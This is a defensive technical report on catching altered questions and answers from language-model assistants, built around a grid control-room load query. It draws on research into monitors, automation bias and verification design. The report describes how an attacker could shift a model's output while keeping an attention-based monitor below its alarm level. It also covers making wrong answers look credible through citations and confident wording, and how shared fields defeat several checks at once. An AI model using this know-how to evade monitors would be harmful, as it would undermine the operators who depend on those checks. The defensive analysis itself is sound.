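Even so, the three studies reveal a weakness in any monitor that only compares *q* with *q′*. A monitor that measures similarity may pass 24 = 3*p*, and even a perfect test of equivalence will pass every successful SECA rewording, because the error occurs later, in the model. Comparing the exact characters catches both, and a company can avoid rejecting a prompt optimiser's legitimate changes by making the comparison before the optimiser runs. This would expose an attacker who changed the text on its way to the optimiser, but not one who controlled the optimiser.

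### The largest shift below the alarm level

A monitor's detection rate on known attacks is weak evidence of how well it would detect an attacker who knows how it works. In *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, Nguyen and Zhu (2026) instead calculate how far an attacker could shift the model's output without triggering the monitor's alarm.

They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P*(*w*) is the normal probability of the next word *w*, and *P*ᵃ(*w*) is its probability under attack, the divergence is

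*D*(*P*ᵃ‖*P*) = Σ *P*ᵃ(*w*) log(*P*ᵃ(*w*)/*P*(*w*)).

It is 0 if nothing changes. If "open" normally has a probability of 0.9 and "closed" 0.1, and an attack reverses them, the value is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76.

The attacker adds a small list of numbers *ζᵢ* to the embedding of each input token. The safety measure is the largest divergence the attacker can achieve under two limits:

max over *ζ* of *D*(*P*ᵃ‖*P*), subject to Σ *wₘ*Δ*Vₘ* ≤ ε and Σ‖*ζᵢ*‖² ≤ ρ.

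The first limit keeps the monitor's reading at or below the alarm level ε, and the second, ρ, restricts the total size of the changes. A lower result means a safer model.

The reading Δ*Vₘ* comes from the model's attention heads, the parts that decide how much weight to give each earlier token. If head *m* gives token *i* the score *sᵢ*, then

Δ*Vₘ* = τ log Σ exp(*sᵢ*/τ) − max *sᵢ*,

where τ is a fixed constant, equal to 8 in the models they tested. The reading is near 0 when one token dominates and rises as attention spreads out. With two tokens, equal scores give 5.5, and a lead of 80 points for one of them gives 0.0004. The monitor averages the readings over all heads with weights *wₘ*.

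Nguyen and Zhu tried the measure on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, two small, old models with 144 attention heads each. The models had to choose an adjective to finish an ambiguous sentence ending in "because it is". With the alarm level set at 0.01, several of GPT-2's large shifts produced monitor readings near or below that level. In two of these, one about a laboratory and one about a restaurant, the prediction changed from "open" to "closed". Many of GPT-Neo's largest shifts produced higher readings, so an operator would have been more likely to get a warning. The paper presents these results in a plot and gives no overall figure for either model. Nguyen and Zhu also show that some changes can leave the reading of such a monitor unchanged.

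The attack needs access to the numbers inside the system, but a browser extension or a relay can only change text. The monitor also measures how concentrated the model's attention is, which has no clear connection to whether an answer fits its question. An ordinary question, such as one about yesterday's load, should produce ordinary attention. A large divergence also does not always mean a harmful change. In one of the GPT-2 examples, the word describing a gate changed from "open" to "unlocked".

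The method of calculation is more useful than this particular monitor. A company could replace Δ*V* with its own monitor's score, limit the attacker to realistic edits, and look for the worst wrong answer that raises no alarm. SECA already does something close to this for an equivalence checker, since it maximises the probability of a wrong answer among the questions the checker accepts.

### One altered question in 10,000

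Even a monitor that detects most attacks can be nearly useless if attacks are rare. Suppose that an attacker alters 1 question in 10,000, and that a monitor detects 90% of altered questions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The attack rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real one. In 10,000 questions, the monitor produces on average

1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false ones.

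In general, if *p* is the share of altered questions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here, about 0.18% of alarms would be genuine, or one in 557. A control room that asked 1,000 questions a day would get 50 false alarms daily and a genuine one about every eleven days, so its staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

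Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only a tenth of a true alarm per 10,000 questions. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more, but for half of the alarms to be genuine, it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 unaltered questions. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a developer would have to test about 33,000 unaltered questions without a single false alarm. The experiments by Xu and Ounis used at most 400 honest answers.

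Requiring two monitors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. In that case, two monitors with the same rates would together give 0.81 true alarms and 25 false ones. But an embedding score and a divergence metric are computed from the same two texts and will tend to fail on the same questions, so the real improvement would be smaller.

If each alarm interrupts a dispatcher, 500 false alarms are intolerable. Software could instead respond to an alarm by sending the original question again over a separate path and comparing the two answers, much as a cache can reject a doubtful match and run the model again. The false alarms would then add about 5% to the number of model runs, and the dispatcher would hear only about answers that disagreed. The second path would have to avoid the component the attacker controls, and for live data both answers would need the same time stamp.

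The same monitor is more informative when a company already suspects an intrusion. If 1 question in 100 is altered, 10,000 questions produce 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of alarms are genuine. An investigator searching the past week's log could reasonably check all 585 alarms.

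## Whether the person who reads the answer notices

If no monitor raises an alarm, the only remaining check on an altered answer is the person who reads it. Many organisations count on this "human in the loop" to catch what the software misses. In recent trials, clinicians caught some wrong answers from language models and accepted many others. How often they caught a wrong answer depended on what they could compare it with and how it looked.

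### Missing an error and deferring to it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for software vulnerabilities, describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by leaving a power station off because the assistant reported yesterday's load. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the tool did not flag, such as planned work on Path 66 that the assistant left out of its reply.

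Either error can happen whether or not the operator doubts the answer. One dispatcher may read "37,900 MW" without questioning it. Another may think the figure looks low but accept it because the assistant is usually right and checking would take ten minutes. The first dispatcher needs a display that shows the conflict, while the second already has a reason to check and needs a quick way to do so.

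Divided attention is part of the reason operators miss wrong answers. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention among tasks. A dispatcher handling many alarms at once has little attention left to check an answer that looks normal.

Dispatchers can also miss a wrong answer without being biased. If the assistant wrongly reports that no request affects Path 66, a careful dispatcher who has nothing to check the report against will believe it as readily as a careless one.

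### Clinicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM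 Clinician.

These averages include three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three cases, where it averaged about 28 points. However, no group worked without advice, so some of the loss may reflect the absence of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. The comparison still applies to a control room that already uses an assistant, because an attack there replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

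*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included an unaided condition. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Much of what looked like deference was therefore the physician and the assistant making the same mistake on a difficult case. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the paper lists the assistant's maker among its author affiliations.

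*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026), an online study, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, 11 of them with wrong recommendations. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They had good reason to be suspicious, since they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right and lost points for accepting a wrong one.

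The participants also rated their trust in each recommendation, and they rated wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. This average difference doesn't show whether people accepted recommendations they doubted. If the half who accepted wrong recommendations trusted them as much as correct ones, and the half who rejected them trusted them 1.6 points less, the average would still be 0.8 points lower, even though nobody had accepted advice they doubted. Comparing the trust ratings for wrong and correct recommendations that people accepted would help settle the question.

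### How an attacker's errors would differ

About half of the advice was wrong in both studies with deliberate errors, whereas an attacker would more likely alter an occasional answer from an assistant that had been right for months. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, came closer to such an attack. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

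An attacker can also choose a plausible error. Some of a model's own mistakes are obvious to any specialist, but if the attacker makes the model report yesterday's load at the same hour, the figure is normal for that time of day.

Other differences make the reader more likely to notice a wrong answer. The physicians in Spain often made the same mistakes as the assistant because the cases were hard. An attacker can corrupt the answer to an easy question, where the reader is more likely to know the right answer. Cusacovich and colleagues also told participants not to use other diagnostic aids, but a dispatcher can consult displays, procedures and colleagues.

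The closest test of an actual attack is the clipboard experiment by Ryu and colleagues, in which most participants submitted the flawed code. The altered medical dialogues had no human readers. There seem to be no trials with grid dispatchers yet. Even in computer security, *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes itself as one of the first controlled experiments on how language models affect human decisions.

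### Citations, links and confident wording

Readers who can't check an answer directly often judge it by its appearance, which an attacker can also change. The American research organisation MITRE lists this as a separate technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, an attacker uses prompts to make parts of a model's response look trustworthy, including its tone, links, recommended next steps, citations, and the details shown about a retrieved document. A relay could edit the same parts directly.

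The entry for *Citations* lists three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation to data the attacker supplied. A reader can expose an invented source by trying to open it. A correct citation to planted data is harder to catch, because the document exists and supports the answer. An altered question can produce an even more convincing citation. In the load example, the assistant would cite the company's own database, which contains the 37,900 MW figure.

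The best evidence on citations comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

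In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong, so switching to the model's answer would have introduced an error. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no source seemed to support the model's, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one seemed to. The model produced the errors itself, and the sources were real guidelines and textbooks. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source on the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the evidence the answer needs.

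The difference is large, but the groups are small and the researchers did not control which answers looked well supported. The physicians judged the sources after seeing the answer, so a persuasive answer may have made its sources look better, rather than the reverse. Researchers could resolve this by randomly attaching supporting, merely relevant or contradictory sources to the same wrong answer.

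Confident wording has a similar effect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reviews research showing that people read a statement without words such as "maybe" as confident, and that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. Earlier studies, which *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises, found that models were less accurate in English when they used expressions of certainty. A relay could make an answer seem more confident by deleting one word, changing "Line A is probably available on 4 May" to "Line A is available on 4 May". A dispatcher would then lose the only hint that the outage plan needed a second look.

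Mator, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogSLLaM* that bold type and bullet points make readers attach importance to claims that may not deserve it. They also say that phrases such as "most people in your position" or "security experts generally recommend" can push a reader towards a chosen conclusion. They propose software to flag such features but report no test with readers.

### Explanations and source links

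An explanation gives the reader more to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

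This result for sources fits the dermatology study if the source's content is what matters. A link can lead the reader to a page that contradicts a wrong answer or to one that only seems to support it. An attacker who controls the cited page would make it agree with the wrong answer.

Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to rely on a wrong answer. That finding rests on only the three explanations, out of 12 for wrong answers, that happened to contradict themselves. An attacker can remove this clue. For instance, Luo and colleagues' hostile relay had the model reword the surrounding text to match the altered field.

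*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. They were randomly assigned to work without a model or to receive GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without a model, and the other two formats brought no significant gain. The table shows the results for cases where the model's diagnosis was wrong.

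| Format of the advice | Wrong diagnoses in 20 cases | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, judged by the top one | 7 | 63–80% |

The model was wrong on different cases in each format, and each figure is based on only four to seven cases, so some of the gap may come from the cases themselves. Still, the radiologists did badly with the list even though it included the correct diagnosis lower down in three of the seven cases. Offering alternatives evidently did not make them doubt the top diagnosis.

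Expertise probably explains why step-by-step reasoning helped here while explanations misled people in the test by Kim and colleagues. A radiologist can compare each step with the image. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. So the useful explanation for a load figure is the time and source of the reading, which a dispatcher can check quickly. An explanation of why demand is low today would only make a wrong number more believable.

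### Displayed uncertainty and traffic lights

Showing readers how sure the model is has worked poorly as a remedy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, four correct and four wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of reasoning, or shading on uncertain words. The shading made people agree with the model more, and the scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on another kind of decision aid, also found no benefit from showing the aid's confidence.

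*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. The method's uncertainty scores are also lowest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim. If an attack changed an operator's question to ask about yesterday's load, the method would likewise flag nothing, because the model would be right to be certain of its answer.

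A warning from other models worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and again put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

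The trial tested both parts together, so it does not show which one helped. The benchmark figure could do harm during an attack, because it measures the model's normal performance and does not reflect changes someone makes to an answer afterwards. The traffic light is more promising, as long as the rating models, like any other monitor, receive the operator's original question by a separate route and have their own access to live data.

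### Answering first and forced checks

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice, such as writing down their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The most effective steps were often the ones users found most frustrating.

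In a trial with 70 American clinicians, those who recorded their own assessment before consulting an AI did no better overall than those who consulted it from the start. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave both groups a customised GPT-4. The clinicians who began with the AI scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, which could also be chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure, the extra time rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

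The advice in that trial was usually good, so clinicians who deferred to it tended to benefit. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how to protect readers from wrong advice. Clinicians who answered first pasted their assessment into the chat along with the case, and the researchers saw signs that this shifted the model's answer towards theirs, even though it had been instructed to work independently. A dispatcher who tells the assistant "I think the load is about 41,000 MW" may likewise get that number back and mistake it for confirmation, so the question should not include the reader's own answer.

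Forcing people to check sources can't help much if those sources make a wrong answer look convincing. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists had to answer first and judge every source before they could continue. They still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one. The study had no comparison group without these steps, so the steps may have prevented other errors.

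### When experts do catch errors

Several studies found more favourable results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They gave up a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

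These rates look much lower than the 50% among nurses and physicians partly because they measure something different. The 7% includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. Among experts who started out right and received wrong advice, the rate must have been higher.

The participants' expertise also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks. Similarly, dermatologists kept 92% of their correct answers when no source supported the model. Experts resist bad advice well when they already have an answer and see no reason to change it.

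Field evidence is also mildly reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, so wholesale copying is unlikely. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) analyzed 3,090 questions from 45 security analysts and found that they used language models mainly to interpret technical data and improve their writing, while keeping the decisions for themselves. This offers less protection than it appears to, because analysts can still base their decisions on an altered interpretation. Over-reliance was a central concern among 25 security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

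### Too many warnings

Each warning added to help people catch errors also competes for their attention. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies can face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and that many companies leave nearly half uninvestigated. Forcing functions can add to the load. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which they made automation bias worse or contributed to alert fatigue among physicians. Frequent false alarms from a text monitor would also add to the load.

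People can also disregard warnings that are mostly right. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts a language model had raised about clinicians' records. The panel judged the model's output at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered 72% of their decisions unjustified. It is unclear from these figures whether the clinicians were tired of alerts, short of time or unconvinced.

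An alert in a control room should therefore be rare and give the dispatcher something to check. For example, "Assistant: 37,900 MW, yesterday's reading; main display: 41,200 MW, current reading" lets a dispatcher find the fault in a few seconds, whereas "This answer may be inaccurate" doesn't show what to check.

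## Checking one control-room answer from question to decision

A control room can show a dispatcher two conflicting figures only if one of them did not pass through the assistant. The load is easy to check because the control system already stores the reading. A summary of tomorrow's outages has no stored equivalent to compare it with, so how much a company can check depends on what its staff ask the assistant.

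### Assistants in control rooms, 2025 and 2026

The California pilot is the best documented. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) calls it the first time a US grid operator has deployed AI to streamline its processes. That can be true only of generative AI, since grid companies already used other machine learning for forecasting. The assistant, Genie, comes from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). It works on requests to take lines or power stations out of service, and the operator processes hundreds of these every day. One of its agents picks out keywords in free-text notes, another finds similar past outages, and another compiles nightly summaries. In July 2025, according to Latitude Media, staff were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to build the pilot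 into the operator's outage software by December.

Genie only advises, and Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that the operator's staff will keep final authority over decisions. The vendor's page, OATI's *AI Genie*, lists an "Autonomy Agent" beside an "Advisor Agent", although it keeps the operator in the loop. The page also advertises a fall in outage processing time from 6 hours to 8 minutes. That figure is hard to judge without a published baseline, and in July 2025 the California operator was still working out how long a review took without the tool.

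eGridGPT, the assistant from NLR, is a research project that connects a language model to grid simulations and visual displays. The laboratory, then called NREL, described its report on the system as the first research effort to apply language models to control-room decisions. Simpler assistants answer questions about written rules. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a group of system operators, mentions custom copilots for desk procedures and protocols, and describes automated decision support as a subject of research. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, covers real-time recommendations too, but from machine learning in general.

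More deployments are likely. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Neither the California operator nor NLR has so far described a language model that operates equipment by itself.

Genie runs in OATI's data centres, where the operator's data is already stored, so questions and answers don't pass through outside relays. An attacker could still tamper with the workstation, the data or the display, and the operator also has to trust OATI's systems.

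### The load question as four fields

This procedure for the load question is an illustration, and all its limits and readings are invented. It combines defences that different research teams proposed or tested separately, and nobody has tested the combination.

At 14:02 a dispatcher types "What is the real-time load?" into a dedicated application, which turns the question into four fields:

- quantity: total demand, measured
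- area: the whole control area
- time: latest reading
- unit: MW

The dispatcher confirms the fields with a keystroke. Each field's value comes from a fixed list, so "latest reading" and "same hour yesterday" are separate menu items. A language model can propose the values because the dispatcher checks them before anything else happens. To keep dispatchers reading the fields, the application should ask for confirmation only when the answer will feed a decision, and highlight any field that differs from the usual choice.

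The application then adds the time of sending and a nonce, a random number that it never uses again. It computes a digest of the whole request,

*d* = H(quantity ‖ area ‖ time ‖ unit ‖ nonce ‖ time sent),

and signs it. As in the system by Luo and colleagues, a gateway in front of the model checks the signature. It also refuses any nonce it has seen before and any request more than 30 seconds old. The grid company or its vendor can run this gateway, so the scheme works without signatures from the large model providers.

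The signed request also forbids stored answers. If a shared cache returns one anyway, the answer will carry the digest of an older question and the application will reject it. As with sign-c, this check would not catch a stored answer from a cache between the gateway and the model. Only the age of the reading would show that the answer was old.

The answer also comes back in fields: the figure (41,200 MW), the area, the reading time (14:02:08), the name of the measurement in the database, and *d*. The program that queried the database fills in the figure and its labels, so the model never retypes them. The model adds any explanation, and the gateway signs everything.

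### Comparing the answer with the source

An ordinary program without a language model now looks up the same quantity. It uses a fixed table to match the fields the dispatcher confirmed to measurements, and ignores the database query the model wrote. Its readings come straight from the control system over a separate one-way link. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, recommends pushing data out of the control network in this way, without giving the AI system a permanent way in.

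Let *v* be the value in the answer, *t* its reading time, and *s*(*t*) the control system's value for that same time. The program accepts the answer if it passes four tests:

1. The digest is *d* and the gateway's signature is valid.
2. The quantity, area and unit match the confirmed fields.
3. The reading is at most 30 seconds old by the program's own clock.
4. |*v* − *s*(*t*)| ≤ 1 MW.

The table shows the last two tests at 14:02:15 for answers that have passed the others.

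| Value in the answer | Reading time in the answer | Control system's value for that time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,200 MW | Today, 14:02:08 | 41,200.4 MW | Accepted: 7 seconds old, 0.4 MW apart |
| 37,900 MW | Yesterday, 14:02:08 | 37,900.2 MW | Rejected: 86,407 seconds old |
| 37,900 MW | Today, 14:02:08 (false) | 41,200.4 MW | Rejected: 3,300.4 MW apart |
| 41,180 MW | Today, 14:02:08 | 41,200.4 MW | Rejected: 20.4 MW apart |

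Because the check compares values for the same moment, its tolerance only has to cover rounding. A simpler rule would compare the answer with the load at the moment of checking, but its tolerance would also have to cover ordinary changes in demand. If the load climbs by 3,000 MW an hour, it rises 25 MW in 30 seconds, and a tolerance of 25 MW would accept the answer of 41,180 MW. Under the same-moment check, an accepted figure can still be 25 MW behind the true load, but this is small compared with the 300 MW margin. A control room with a smaller margin would need a shorter age limit.

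For a single value, the application should simply show the control system's reading, because once the program has read the load, nobody needs the language model's answer. Comparing the model's answer with the control system's readings becomes useful when the assistant combines many values, for example in a report on a dozen heavily loaded lines. The program can then reread each figure while the model does the searching and writing.

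### Mismatches, the log and the fallback

A test can fail without an attack. The database may have corrected a reading, or the answer may have arrived late, so the application asks once more with a new nonce. If the second answer also fails, the application hides the assistant's text and shows the two figures with their times. The dispatcher works from the control system's reading and, if the decision can wait, compares it with the load forecast or calls a neighbouring control room. Dispatchers at that desk stop using the assistant for consequential questions until security staff have investigated.

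Where they should look first depends on which test failed. A wrong digest suggests a change between the application and the gateway, or a stored answer. If only the age is wrong, they should look for a cache behind the gateway or a query for the wrong time. A wrong value with a correct digest and a current time suggests that someone altered the assistant's copy of the data, or altered the answer before the gateway signed it.

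They will also need records from more than one place. CISA recommends logging timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI its own identity in the log, distinct from any user's or machine's. Zhang and colleagues would add the raw prompt and, for each retrieved document, its identifier, source and age, along with a hash of the passage used. For the load question, the entry would contain:

- from the application: the typed question, the confirmed fields, the nonce, *d*, and the answer as displayed
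- from the gateway: the question as received, the data request, the reading and its source, the model's version, and the answer as produced
- from the checking program: the control system's value, the result of each test, and the time
- from the dispatcher: the decision, such as "no extra station started"

All four parts include *d*, so an investigator can link them. If different administrators control the application's log and the gateway's, an intruder who edits only one will create a mismatch between them. Few companies seem close to keeping such records. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

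If no answer passes the tests within ten seconds, the application shows the control system's reading with the words "assistant unavailable". A dispatcher who asked for the load loses almost nothing, because the reading answers the question. CISA asks for such a fallback in general terms, with thresholds for returning to conventional systems or manual work.

If OATI's figures are right, going back to manual work on outage requests means going from 8 minutes to 6 hours, or 45 times as long. A company that has cut its staff to suit the faster process may not have enough people left who can do the work by hand. An attacker could exploit this without falsifying any answers, because damaging the signatures would be enough to force the return to manual work. The company therefore has to practise manual work and plan for it in spring and autumn, when California's maintenance requests peak.

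### What each check catches

The table compares the checks across five places where someone could tamper. "Device" means malicious code on the dispatcher's workstation that acts before the application signs the question. "Display" means a change to the screen after the answer has passed every check.

| Check | Device | Relay | Cache | Data | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher confirms the fields on the workstation | Catches a visible change, misses one the code hides | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
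| Signed request with nonce and time | Misses | Catches altered or repeated questions | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Signed answer with the question's digest | Misses | Catches altered or swapped answers | Catches, except behind the gateway | Misses | Misses |
| Age limit on the reading | Misses if the code also changes the time field | Catches late answers | Catches old readings | Misses false readings with a current time | Misses |
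| Direct reading, shown on a separate screen | Catches only if the dispatcher reads the labels there | Catches wrong values | Catches wrong values | Catches a falsified copy, misses false readings at the source | Catches if the dispatcher compares the screens |
| Load forecast and independent meters | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches large errors | Misses |

Tampering in a relay is the easiest to catch, since four of the checks address it. The workstation is the weakest point. If malicious code there changes the time field to "same hour yesterday" and hides the change during confirmation, the application signs a request for yesterday's load. The age limit no longer applies because the request is for an old reading. The checking program looks up the same reading and finds 37,900 MW, so every automatic test passes.

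### When several checks miss together

Adding checks seems to reduce the risk very quickly. If each of three checks misses 10% of altered questions and their misses are independent, all three miss only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Of 10,000 altered questions, ten would get through.

Checks that rely on the same information do not miss independently. Let *c* be the share of altered questions that all three miss for a common reason. For each check to miss 10% in total, it must miss a share *m* = (0.10 − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the rest. If those remaining misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

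*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*³.

With *c* = 5%, *m* is about 5.3% and the result is 5.01%, so 501 altered questions get through instead of ten. Testing each check separately can't reveal the problem, because each would still miss exactly 10%.

An attacker who knows the system can choose to alter a field that all the checks depend on. In the workstation attack, the signature, the age limit and the direct reading all depend on the altered time field. A fourth check that used the same field would not help, and neither would asking a second language model the altered question. The second model's agreement would make 37,900 MW look more trustworthy.

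Checks that judge the text of an answer can also share a weakness. Luo and colleagues report that content detectors caught only 30% of changes on coding tasks. Three such detectors would together miss 34% of changes if their errors were independent, but could miss close to 70% if they all look for the same suspicious patterns.

The remedy is to give at least one check its own source for whatever the other checks share. For the load, a separate screen can use its own clock to mark any reading that isn't current, whatever the request asked for. It would show "37,900 MW, 24 hours old" in a different colour, and an attacker would have to control both machines to prevent this warning. The dispatcher still has to look at the screen, though a coloured warning is easier to notice than a date in small print.

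A company can measure the combined miss rate by altering questions at each place listed in the table and counting how many pass every check. If none of 3,000 alterations at one place gets through, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate for alterations of that type is below about 0.1%. The test provides little evidence about types of alteration the testers did not think of.

### Procedures, summaries and empty answers

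Many useful answers can't be checked by rereading a single value. Suppose a dispatcher asks how to restore line A after a fault. Software can check that the cited procedure exists, that the cited version is in force, and that the quoted passage matches the document word for word. The application should then display the passage itself, since the model's paraphrase could drop a condition. These steps don't establish that the assistant picked the right procedure, or that no exception in another section applies.

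In OATI's example, Genie narrows hundreds of documents to the three most relevant, then to the paragraphs that matter. An operator can read all three documents. If an altered question pushes another document off the list, the three citations will still be genuine. The log can record which documents the search returned and in what order, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but this helps an investigator more than it helps the dispatcher.

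A program can check a summary for completeness. Suppose the outage system holds 214 requests for tomorrow and the assistant flags five as concerns. The program can use the request numbers to confirm that each of the 214 appears exactly once, either flagged or cleared. This catches a deleted request but not a dangerous one that the assistant has wrongly cleared.

Spot checks are a poor defence against an attacker who hides one dangerous request among the 209 cleared ones. A person who opens ten at random has a 4.8% chance of finding it, and would have to open about 105 to have an even chance. Spot checks are better for estimating how often the assistant makes mistakes in ordinary use.

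When the assistant finds nothing, a conventional search can sometimes show that it missed a request. If the assistant reports that no request affects Path 66 tomorrow, a program can search the outage system for requests that name Path 66 and tomorrow's date. Any match proves the answer wrong, but the answer could still be wrong without one, because people use the assistant to find requests whose notes describe a problem in different words.

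For these questions, the procedure can verify that the question arrived intact, that the answer belongs to it and that the sources are genuine, but it does not check the judgment the assistant used to reach the answer. The assistant can tell a dispatcher where to look, but a person should read the sources before issuing a switching order. CISA similarly suggests feeding AI recommendations into a company's existing process for approving changes. In an outage review, an engineer who runs the usual power-flow study could discover that the assistant left something out.

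### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

Nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, issued the joint principles on 3 December 2025 for operational technology, meaning systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. They describe language models as typically running on business networks, possibly with data exported from the control network. An assistant that dispatchers consult in real time is closer to operations than this typical use.

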